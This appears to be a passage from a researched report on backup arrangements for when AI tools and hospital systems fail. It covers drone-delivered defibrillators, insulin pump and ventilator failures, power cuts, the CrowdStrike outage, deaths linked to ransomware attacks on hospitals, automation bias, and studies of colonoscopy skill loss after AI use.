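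A conventional service that always runs alongside the AI doesn't have to be started when the AI is disabled. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care*, apply this idea to cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. They propose that AI help dispatchers recognise an arrest during an emergency call, and that a drone then deliver a defibrillator, which can shock the heart back into rhythm. An ambulance would be sent, and the dispatcher would coach the caller through chest compressions, whatever the AI concluded and whether or not a drone could fly.

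Sending an ambulance at the same time as the drone can save minutes that affect whether the patient survives. Suppose the ambulance takes ten minutes and the drone turns back after four. If the dispatcher waited for the drone to fail before sending the ambulance, it would arrive after fourteen minutes instead of ten. According to Li and colleagues, the chance of survival falls by about 7–10% for every minute that compressions and defibrillation are delayed.

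In a Swedish trial of drones carrying defibrillators, patients often had only the conventional ambulance service. Drones took off for only 72 of 211 suspected cardiac arrests, partly because the rules excluded darkness, bad weather and young children. In the 55 cases with both arrival times recorded, the drone arrived before the ambulance 37 times, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds. Of those 37 patients, 18 were in cardiac arrest. Bystanders attached the defibrillator pads to six of the 18, and the two who needed a shock received one.

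The proposal also has smaller fallbacks. If fast mobile data fails, communication switches to older networks, then to voice or text. If the drone cannot deliver, dispatchers can direct people to a fixed defibrillator or alert trained volunteers nearby. Li and colleagues also call for reserve battery power, but a drone can carry only limited weight. A standard defibrillator weighs 1.5–2.5 kg, which can restrict the drone to a radius of about 10–15 km. Designers of wearable devices have a similar problem, since the user has to carry any spare batteries.

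Two services that run in parallel can still depend on the same bystander. Compressions were supposed to continue regardless of the drone, but in simulations a person alone with the patient stopped them for a median of about 94 seconds to fetch the defibrillator it delivered. Li and colleagues suggest sending a second responder to collect the defibrillator, though nobody has yet tested their full system in real emergencies.

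A blind person who keeps using a white cane while an app describes the street can still find the kerb if the app crashes or is wrong. The cane can't detect the colour of a traffic light, but it works as a backup without an alarm or a changeover, and its user practises with it on every walk.

### When the old pathway has gone

Hospitals often cannot keep a conventional service running alongside the AI, because they have rebuilt their work around it. Between 2019 and 2021, Macrae conducted 40 interviews with 35 people involved in healthcare AI in England, including regulators, developers and clinicians. They worried about failure cascades, in which one problem spreads through a system of care with few chances to stop it. An AI tool might suddenly disappear because it had a technical fault or its maker closed.

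Buying another tool would not quickly solve the problem. The interviewees said that these systems are highly specialised and that hospitals redesign whole care pathways around what a particular one can do. For example, a tool might deliver scan results within seconds, while the patient is still in the room, instead of several weeks later. Appointments, staffing and follow-up then depend on immediate results. A replacement that took a day, or recognised a different set of abnormalities, would not fit the new pathway.

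Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to read scans from 40 patients a day and has kept only enough specialists to read ten a day by hand. After five days without the tool, 150 scans are waiting. The tool can read them within minutes once it returns, but the patients have gone home. Staff have to call back anyone with a worrying result, and some of those patients may have needed treatment that week.

The interviews record experts' fears rather than cascades that Macrae observed, and they predate the spread of large language models in hospitals. The mechanism is still plausible, and it makes a second AI tool less useful than the q² estimate, which holds only if the backup can do the same job immediately. Macrae proposes building in "failure isolators", which expose a failure and keep it from spreading, and the interviewees wanted each tool to have a narrow, regularly audited function. A clinic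 could also send one patient in ten through the old pathway every week. This would cost money and make those patients wait longer, so it would be fair only for conditions where the delay is harmless.

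## How long people can go without the system, and how long outages last

How much backup a system needs depends on how long its user can go without it and how long it is likely to stay out of action. The user stays safe if:

time until the function returns < time the backup lasts + time to harm once the backup ends

A repair, a spare machine or a person doing the job by hand can restore the function. If that reliably happens before harm begins, the device can stop and raise an alarm. Otherwise, a backup has to last at least as long as the gap between when harm would begin and when the function returns. This calculation assumes that the backup keeps the user in good condition, since someone who has had too little insulin all night can go less time without it in the morning.

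### From seconds to weeks

The "basis" column below shows whether each time comes from a clinical source or is an estimate based on how the function works, not on measurements in patients.

| What the person loses | Time to harm | What changes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, for someone who depends on a pacemaker | Seconds until they faint, minutes until they may die | Whether the heart produces a slow rhythm of its own | Estimate |
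| Ventilation, for a near-continuous user | Minutes | Any ability to breathe unaided, a helper with a resuscitation bag | Survey of nurses |
| Ventilation, for a night-time user | Hours or longer, but minutes if they cannot take off a sealed mask | Hand strength, chest infections | Estimate |
| Insulin from a pump | 4–6 hours until ketones may develop | Illness, insulin still in the body, spare insulin | Clinical review |
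| A powered wheelchair | Minutes on a road or in severe cold, hours at home | Ability to shift weight, a phone within reach | Estimate |
| A visual aid | Seconds at a road crossing, hours or days at home | A white cane and practice with it | Estimate |
| A medication reminder | Hours to weeks | The drug and the number of missed doses | Estimate |

A wheelchair that stops working in the kitchen is a nuisance for an hour or two, although a user who cannot shift their weight will eventually develop pressure sores. If it stops on a level crossing, the user must get clear before the next train arrives. Missing one cholesterol tablet hardly matters, but missing a dose of an epilepsy drug can lead to a seizure the same day.

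The best clinical evidence on how long people can go without a system is for insulin pumps. Pumps deliver only rapid-acting insulin, so a user whose catheter blocks or pump breaks has no long-acting insulin to rely on. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls* warns that ketones may develop within four to six hours. Ketones can then make the blood dangerously acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis.

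*Diabetes and technology*, an update for hospital doctors, advises them to give insulin in another form within an hour of stopping a pump, which leaves a few hours' margin for delays. According to the UK guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, manufacturers can typically supply a replacement pump within 24 hours. If a pump breaks at 20:00, ketones could develop between midnight and 02:00, up to 20 hours before the replacement arrives. The guideline therefore advises users to keep insulin pens for emergencies. A pen is a good backup because it is cheap and shares no parts with the pump, but it only helps if the user knows the pump has failed.

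*A Case of Multifactorial Diabetic Ketoacidosis Acquired in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a delirious patient whose insulin infusion was paused when his glucose fell to 69 mg/dL. About three hours later it had risen to 182, and the protocol called for restarting the infusion at half the previous rate. Staff did not restart it or record the hourly readings that the protocol required. The next reading, about seven and a half hours later, was 471, by which time he had gone 11 hours without the infusion. The case shows that a handover can be slow even on a staffed ward, but the patient was critically ill and had other risk factors, so the timing may not apply to a healthy person at home.

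*Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* attributed 24 of 306 ketoacidosis admissions at a Norwegian hospital over ten years to a failed insulin pump. Those 24 were 29% of the 83 admissions in which the patient was using a pump. Three of the 24 failures involved automated insulin delivery. The study counted only people who reached hospital, so it can't be used to estimate how often a failed pump does harm.

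Only a minority of people on home ventilators appear to need them almost continuously. *National survey*, a study of home ventilation in Hungary, found that 74.2% of patients needed their ventilator for less than 8 hours a day, 15.4% for 8 to 16 hours, and 10.4% for more than 16 hours. But even someone who needs a ventilator only at night can be in danger if it stops while they are wearing the mask. In *Health System Factors Affecting the Experience of Non-Invasive Ventilation Provision*, people with neuromuscular disorders in New Zealand feared that they would suffocate during a power cut because they could not remove the mask themselves.

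### Power cuts

Some of the New Zealand patients had a backup battery from their hospital, while others had to buy their own. One had no battery because it cost $700. A carer pointed out that the patient would sleep through a power cut because "nothing in this house will beep at her". *Home mechanical ventilation*, a clinical review, lists an external battery and a hand-operated resuscitation bag among the equipment that home ventilation requires, so by that standard a health service that supplies only the ventilator leaves out necessary equipment.

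The right size for a battery depends on the longest power cuts, which an average doesn't show. *Assessment of a storage system to deliver uninterrupted therapeutic oxygen* reports 1,284 cuts in 75 days at a hospital in a resource-limited setting, averaging about three minutes each. About 98% lasted less than 100 minutes, but these made up only 13% of the time without power. Cuts of more than 400 minutes made up over 85% of that time, although there cannot have been more than about a dozen. The longest lasted 1,720 minutes, or nearly 29 hours.

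The researchers also assessed a reservoir that keeps oxygen flowing when the power fails. The hospital had no power for 4,295 minutes during the study. The reservoir could cover nearly all the individual power cuts, but it ran out in the rest, leaving 1,884 minutes without oxygen, a reduction of 56%.

Most homes in rich countries lose power far less often than this hospital did. Their outages probably follow the same pattern of many brief cuts and a few very long ones, since a tripped switch takes minutes to reset and a storm can bring down lines for days.

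### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Staff had to repair each machine by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on US hospitals by scanning their networks from the internet. The researchers were already running these scans to look for ransomware attacks, so they could compare the outage with the previous two weeks.

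The study used two kinds of scan. One probed each hospital's internet addresses every three hours, counted how many answered, and recorded an outage when the count was at least two standard deviations from normal. The other tested the connection that lets outside programs request data from the hospital's record system every two and a half hours. Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a disruption. The address scans alone detected 460 of these, the record-system scans alone detected 206, and both detected 93.

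Four researchers then tried to work out what each of 1,098 affected services did, for example by visiting its web address and reading the page's code. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing records and scans and for monitoring unborn babies. Another 169 were operational, such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research. They classed 631 as either irrelevant to care or impossible to identify, so the true number of patient-facing services may be higher.

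Most hospitals recovered the same day. In the address scans, 58.1% of the flagged hospitals appeared to be back to normal within six hours, while 7.8% took more than 48 hours. (Tully and colleagues sometimes describe these as percentages of services, but they fit the 553 hospitals that the scans detected.) For the record-system connections, the median outage was 5.1 hours, and the middle half lasted between 2.5 and 8.1 hours. These times are approximate because the scans were two or three hours apart.

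Internet scanning can show that a service stopped responding, but not whether a patient was harmed. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that a record system unreachable from outside may still work on the wards. The scans can also miss failures in cloud services and in systems behind firewalls, which would include many bedside devices. All the hospitals used record software from one supplier, Epic, and the study had no data on deaths, errors or delayed treatment. The figure of 239 is therefore a count of services whose loss could have affected patients, not of injuries.

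Some hospitals responded by postponing care for patients who could wait. Mass General Brigham in Boston cancelled all non-urgent visits but stayed open for emergencies, according to TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*. This is a sensible way to ration care during an outage, as long as staff can identify urgent patients without access to records.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

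Ransomware locks an organisation's computer systems, and the attackers demand payment to unlock them. The strongest evidence that such attacks kill patients comes from a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. *Hacked to Pieces* matched records of 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

The main analysis concerns patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. These patients are sicker than those who left in the preceding five weeks, because people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. To remove this difference, the researchers compared it with the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack:

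effect = (D1 − D0 at attacked hospitals) − (D1 − D0 at comparison hospitals)

D1 is the share of patients who died in hospital among those who were there on the day of the attack. D0 is the same share among patients whose stay ended in the five weeks before. The researchers used two comparison groups: hospitals in the same state but outside the local market, and hospitals that suffered an attack more than five weeks later.

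| Patients already in hospital | Comparison group | Rise in share who died in hospital | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | Same state | 0.77 percentage points | 20.7% |
| All attacks | Attacked later | 1.2 points | 36.0% |
| The 31 most disruptive attacks | Range across both | 1.28–1.87 points | 35.9–55.3% |
| Black patients | Range across both | 2.20–2.27 points | 61.8–73.0% |

A rise of 1.2 percentage points is about one extra death for every 83 patients. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) later published a revised version under the same title. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives a relative rise of 34–38%.

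The working paper also suggests how an attack does harm. In the first week, revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44.1%, which suggests doctors had to manage with far fewer scans. Ambulance arrivals fell by 26.2%. Inpatient numbers also fell, entirely because of fewer unplanned admissions, so these hospitals were turning away emergencies as well as routine cases. Patient numbers recovered within two to three weeks.

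The evidence has several weaknesses. The 0.77-point result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Deaths within 30 days of discharge did not rise by a similar amount, possibly because delayed discharges led some people to die in hospital who would otherwise have died soon after leaving. The study covers older patients, and many of the attacks happened during the pandemic. It also can't show which lost system mattered, since an attack can disable records, scans and drug-dispensing machines at once. Even so, the larger effect in the most disruptive attacks is what we would expect if the outages caused the deaths.

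Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths there. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* examined hospitals next to one that was attacked in 2021. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, survival with good brain function fell from 40.0% before the attack to 4.5% during it, then returned to 41.2%. These figures rest on very few patients, and 4.5% would fit one survivor among 22. The two findings are compatible because most patients can tolerate a longer ambulance journey or a crowded emergency department, while someone in cardiac arrest has only minutes. A rise in deaths among cardiac arrest patients could easily be missed in an average across all patients.

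An attack can also kill by delaying a test result. On June 3, 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other laboratory work for hospitals in south-east London. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists hospitals, mental-health services and GP practices in six boroughs among those affected. Two hospital trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments, according to The Independent's *Cyber attack on hospitals ‘contributed to patient death’* (2025). Patient Safety Learning, which carries the original report by the trade magazine HSJ, says more than a thousand operations were cancelled.

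One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to the death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* reports that the trust named several contributing factors, so we can't conclude that the patient would have survived with a prompt result.

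Synnovis also shows why a single time to harm for "blood tests" would be misleading. A routine cholesterol test can wait for months, but a test for bleeding or serious infection may be needed within the hour. The laboratory often can't tell which tests are urgent unless the doctor who ordered them marks them.

### Hospital outages in 2026

Hospitals hit by cyberattacks in 2026 took anywhere from two days to about six weeks to recover.

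The University of Mississippi Medical Center closed its clinics across the state on February 19 after ransomware took its record system offline. Its hospitals and emergency departments stayed open, with staff writing notes and orders on paper, and the center tried to schedule time-sensitive care such as chemotherapy. The clinics reopened eleven days later, on March 2 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Children with complex medical conditions were among those who missed appointments and operations, according to Our Tupelo's *UMMC officials say normal operations will resume Monday after cyberattack*.

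Luminis Health, which runs two hospitals in Maryland, took about six weeks to restore all its systems after a cyberattack around the start of September (Boteler, 2026, in *Luminis Health says systems are back online after cyberattack*). In October, University Hospitals in Cleveland disconnected its systems from the internet after detecting unusual activity on its servers (News 5 Cleveland, 2026, in *University Hospitals confirms cybersecurity incident caused outage, some services still disrupted*). Patients could use its online portal again by November 7, about two weeks later, but new test results might still appear late (Gray, 2026, in *University Hospitals says MyChart now accessible after cybersecurity incident*).

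The University of New Mexico's hospitals recovered fastest. On October 26, managers told staff to unplug every desktop computer. The hospitals diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day (Greig, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, 2026). All facilities were fully working two days later (Greig, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*, 2026). Officials said the attack had reached only end-user devices, not the core servers (EMS1, *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances*, 2026), which probably explains much of the faster recovery. Even two hours of diversion matter, because the hospital has the state's only top-level trauma centre.

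Surveys suggest such a quick recovery is unusual. Cybersecurity Dive cites a 2024 survey by the security firm Sophos in which only 22% of healthcare organisations had fully recovered from ransomware within a week, while nearly 40% took more than a month. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average at more than 24 days when an attack forces a hospital into downtime procedures. Both sources may overstate typical recovery times, because Sophos sells protection against these attacks and minor incidents may go uncounted. Even so, like the 2026 cases, they suggest that planners should prepare for outages lasting weeks.

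### What an eight-hour backup covers

Suppose a backup lasts eight hours. It could be a ventilator battery, or an offline copy of patients' drug charts that is too outdated to trust after a shift.

| Disruption | Duration | Time left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of the power cuts at the monitored hospital | Under 100 minutes | None |
| Median record-system outage, CrowdStrike | 5.1 hours | None |
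| Longest power cut at the monitored hospital | 28 hours 40 minutes | 20 hours 40 minutes |
| Slowest 7.8% of hospitals, CrowdStrike | Over 48 hours | Over 40 hours |
| University of New Mexico | About 2 days | About 40 hours |
| Mississippi clinics | 11 days | More than 10 days |
| Luminis Health | About 6 weeks | Nearly all of it |

The backup fully covers almost every short disruption but none of the long ones. It would look excellent if judged by the number of disruptions it covers, because short power cuts are so common, but much worse if judged by the hours without service.

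If a power cut lasts ten hours and a device's battery lasts eight, the user goes two hours without the device. The harm this does depends on the person. Someone who cannot breathe unaided will die unless help arrives. Someone whose insulin pump stops at the eighth hour would probably get through the last two without a build-up of ketones, and someone sitting comfortably at home in a powered wheelchair would mostly be inconvenienced.

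A bigger battery is often a poor solution. At the monitored hospital, extending battery life from eight hours to sixteen would have made no difference in at least 98% of the power cuts, and the battery would still have run out almost 13 hours before the longest one ended. A way to recharge the battery, such as a generator or a car socket, does more for the same money if someone is there to connect it. Eight hours is also long enough to move a ventilator user to a hospital with its own power, but only if someone decides to do so while the battery still has charge.

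For outages that last weeks, a hospital needs a way of working that it can sustain indefinitely. Staff in Mississippi worked on paper for about eight days before they could open patient records again, but closing the clinics had reduced their workload. The White House has started a six-month pilot, Project Lifeline 250, which includes sending physical backup devices to rural hospitals after an attack so they can keep providing critical care. This makes sense as a second stage, but hospitals still have to cope until the devices arrive.

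### The missing evidence on AI tools

Nearly all this evidence concerns general hospital computing and electrical power. None of these studies measured what happened to patients who lost an AI tool, and such measurements appear scarce. Hospital AI may well have failed in many of the same outages, because a program that reads scans is useless when the imaging system is offline. But nobody can separate the effect of losing the AI from the effect of losing the scans.

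Ransomware attacks on hospitals are a better guide to how long an AI outage could last than to how many deaths it would cause. An AI tool that runs on a hospital's own computers will be out for at least as long as they are, so a hospital that relies on one should plan for weeks without it. Outages at AI and cloud companies have mostly been much shorter, as the one-hour and six-hour examples in the previous section suggest. The rise in deaths after ransomware attacks reflects the loss of many systems at once, so losing a single AI tool that staff can do without would probably do less harm. The harm could be greater than after a ransomware attack if the hospital has dismissed the people who used to do the tool's work.

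Researchers could measure this directly with the method from *Hacked to Pieces*. They would compare the outcomes of patients who were already in hospital when a tool went down with those of patients at hospitals that use the same kind of tool from another supplier. Hospitals have the patient records, but suppliers would have to publish reliable outage logs. There are no claims data to link to these logs for blind people, wheelchair users and people who rely on a companion chatbot, so researchers would have to ask them.

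## Whether reliance erodes the ability to take over

A handover works only if the person taking control can still do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to undermine this ability. Designers automate whatever they can, then leave an operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. An expert who spends months only watching gradually loses the skills needed to take over. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

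In the earlier example, the wife of the man on a ventilator needed an assumed 70 seconds to understand the alarm and give the first effective breaths, which left 90 seconds to spare. If she hasn't touched the resuscitation bag for two years and takes twice as long, only 20 seconds remain. A more reliable ventilator would lead to fewer emergencies, but she would probably respond more slowly to each one because she would have had less practice.

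### Trusting a system that is wrong

In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA defines three effects that automation can have on its users:

- Skill degradation is a decline in the ability to make and carry out decisions, which can lead to forgetting if automation consistently does both.
- Automation bias is a tendency to believe information from automation more readily, without verifying it.
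- Complacency means monitoring the technology less often or less vigilantly, because the user suspects fewer errors and has more faith in its accuracy.

Skill degradation causes harm after a system stops, whereas automation bias and complacency cause harm while it is still running, because someone who trusts a faulty system has no reason to take over. Automation bias and complacency are therefore most dangerous when a system fails silently.

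*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on how AI affects doctors' reasoning, including an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

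| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers judged fewer than half of the cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These results are a poor guide to ordinary practice because 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, a much higher share than in systems hospitals use, and no patient depended on the answers.

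A missing alert can mislead people too. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also describes, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them.

Teaching people about AI may not be enough to prevent this. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through written cases with advice from a language model. Those given deliberately flawed advice reasoned less accurately than those given the model's unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. In another experiment, bad advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, which suggests that people have trouble rejecting confident advice from any source.

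### The Polish colonoscopy study

It is harder to establish whether doctors lose skill by working with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

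In late 2021, the centres installed an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from about three months before the tool arrived with those from the AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation so the doctors could get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

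Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost identical in the two periods. That is reassuring, but the doctors found only about 90 in total, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

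Other changes could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more often male, which raises it. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. They also compared autumn with winter and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed to the workload. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so hurried or tired doctors may have missed more adenomas. The real increase was probably larger, because the second figure omits the first 100 procedures at each centre.

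Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". By December 2025 they were more cautious, which fits the study's design better. In a reply to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025, a letter with the same title as the study), they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said better studies must determine whether the effect is genuine.

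In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who lets the AI watch for growths may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel, which could be a good exchange. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI turned off.

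The Polish results raise doubt about that remedy. The doctors were already working without AI in 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies (47%). If their loss of skill was real, this much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may also need feedback, because a doctor who misses a growth in an ordinary colonoscopy usually never finds out.

### Later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

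| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases, and the less experienced group's apparent gain almost vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

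This study is better evidence than the Polish one in some respects, since the researchers planned the comparison in advance and followed each doctor through all three phases. But it cannot rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. These doctors gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, which leaves little data on them. The study's measure also ignores polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss any loss confined to those.

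Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill might appear while doctors use AI regularly and fade after they stop. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the AI was on, possibly because they were waiting for its marks instead of searching. That habit could explain the loss, and doctors could later unlearn it.

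That would be little reassurance in an outage. The final phase in Norway took place, on average, four to six months after the phase with AI, which left time to readjust. A doctor whose AI fails was using it the day before, and so is in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

Two other studies suggest that doctors' skills do not decline and may even improve. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their unaided detection did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so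 individual differences may explain the result. Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, describes the Polish study as the only direct evidence on skill loss, but omits the Norwegian trial from that June.

This evidence makes a small, temporary loss of skill plausible but doesn't prove a lasting one. Even a real loss might be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points when the AI is on and lose 6.0 when it is off, a clinic that uses the AI in more than 43% of procedures finds adenomas in more patients than if it had never used the AI.

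But the trials may exaggerate the gain. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in the unaided groups could have lost skill through using AI on other patients. If all 6.0 points of the loss were present in those groups, the true gain would be only 2.1 points, and the AI would have to be on for about 74% of procedures to offset the loss. A reasonably dependable tool would still be on that often. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies during a short outage, so skill loss is a greater danger in work that can't wait, or when an outage lasts for weeks.

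### Skilled people, but too few of them

Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026), in *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, warn that human oversight is not a sufficient safeguard, because the person taking over must still be competent and must recognise that the technology has failed. When AI misses a growth, they suggest falling back on "independent human inspection", which depends on the skill that the Polish study calls into question.

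Even if staff keep their skills, those skills are of little use when nobody is free to apply them. Suppose software monitors 24 patients overnight, and the hospital's outage plan has nurses check each patient every hour. At five minutes per check, that adds 120 minutes of work to every hour, enough to occupy two nurses full-time. If the ward has three nurses, all already busy, the plan will fail however skilled they are. A refresher course would not solve this staffing problem, nor would hiring more people restore lost skills.

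Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that writing down a fallback gives no protection unless the organisation also provides the resources to run it. If the plan relies on people, they have to be available, still able to work without the AI, and in regular enough practice to stay capable. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional", and the organisation has no alternative to the AI, even if its records list one.

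Shelby's examples come from British financial firms. One firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a call centre large enough to handle every query as a fallback. If the firm later shrinks the call centre to save money, the fallback will no longer be adequate, but the written plan may stay the same. Shelby offers a framework rather than evidence about how often this happens. Hospitals face the same temptation, since they often buy such tools to save staff time, and sick patients are less able to wait than bank customers.

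Nurses' working conditions also affect whether they can take over. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) draws on focus groups and workshops with nurses to describe Susan, a fictional nurse who uses at least eight kinds of AI in a twelve-hour night shift. She spends much of her time correcting AI-written notes and orders. A remote nurse whose name and location she never learns sends her to check on a patient. An AI system scheduled her for the shift against her wishes, and all week she could find nobody on staff who could override it.

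Wells and Park wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. They describe the spread of AI in hospitals as haphazard and seemingly covert. Susan is a composite character, so her story can show what kinds of problems nurses face, but not how common they are or whether patients come to harm. The scheduling system is still a clear example of a missing handover, because a hospital can't take back control if no one on duty has the authority. Susan's paperwork also suggests that AI may not free up the time a fallback would need.

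According to the paper, there is no shortage of nurses. If so, hospitals could hire nurses to staff their fallbacks, and failing to do so is a decision about money. But if there is a shortage, a hospital may be unable to find the nurses at any price and should avoid relying on a plan that needs them.

### The case for limiting reliance

Patients and their families can lose skills too. Someone whose pump has calculated every insulin dose for five years may have forgotten how to work one out, and a relative who has never done a task by hand will have to learn it in an emergency. Occasionally practising without the system, leaving the user some tasks and keeping carers involved takes a little effort, but it prepares people for a failure when no help is available. It also offers some protection against silent failures, because someone who still does part of the work is more likely to notice a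 wrong answer.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied AI systems that already work this way. Their interviews covered 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment, which was mild in 22 cases, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers spoke with 31 of them and learned about the other 14 from doctors and relatives. The systems included medical question-answering assistants, memory exercises, health apps and conversational companions.

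Some of these systems prompted people to remember things for themselves. When one man mislaid his medicine, the app asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before, and he worked out step by step where it was. Other systems kept relatives involved. When another man tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required a second person's face before allowing it.

Carers and doctors generally welcomed such checks, but nearly all the people with mild impairment found some of these features restrictive or tiring. One objected to having to consult his family about matters he could settle alone: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman said the features had become barriers, since tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and involved other people. The face check could also introduce a new failure, leaving a man unable to change his own reminder while his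 daughter is on a flight.

People with severe impairment seemed to have fewer complaints. Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as satisfaction, since these people used the systems less, expected less of them and often had carers choosing for them. The researchers also heard about all 11 of these people through someone else.

The interviews show how people experience limits on reliance, but they provide no evidence that the limits work, because the study did not test whether prompting preserved memory or how people coped when a system failed. The study supports adjusting the limits to the person. A prompt that helps someone with mild impairment on a good morning may be an ordeal when they are exhausted, and prompting will not restore an ability that dementia has removed. As the condition progresses, it makes more sense to make sure a carer stays practised at the task than to keep testing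 the user.

### What a blind person cannot practise

The case for limiting reliance depends on the user having an ability to preserve, and a blind person has none for tasks that require sight. Hu and colleagues classify 35% of the assistance tasks they collected as reading and text access. A blind person who leaves the app off for a day does not get better at reading printed labels. They go without the information or wait for somebody to read it to them.

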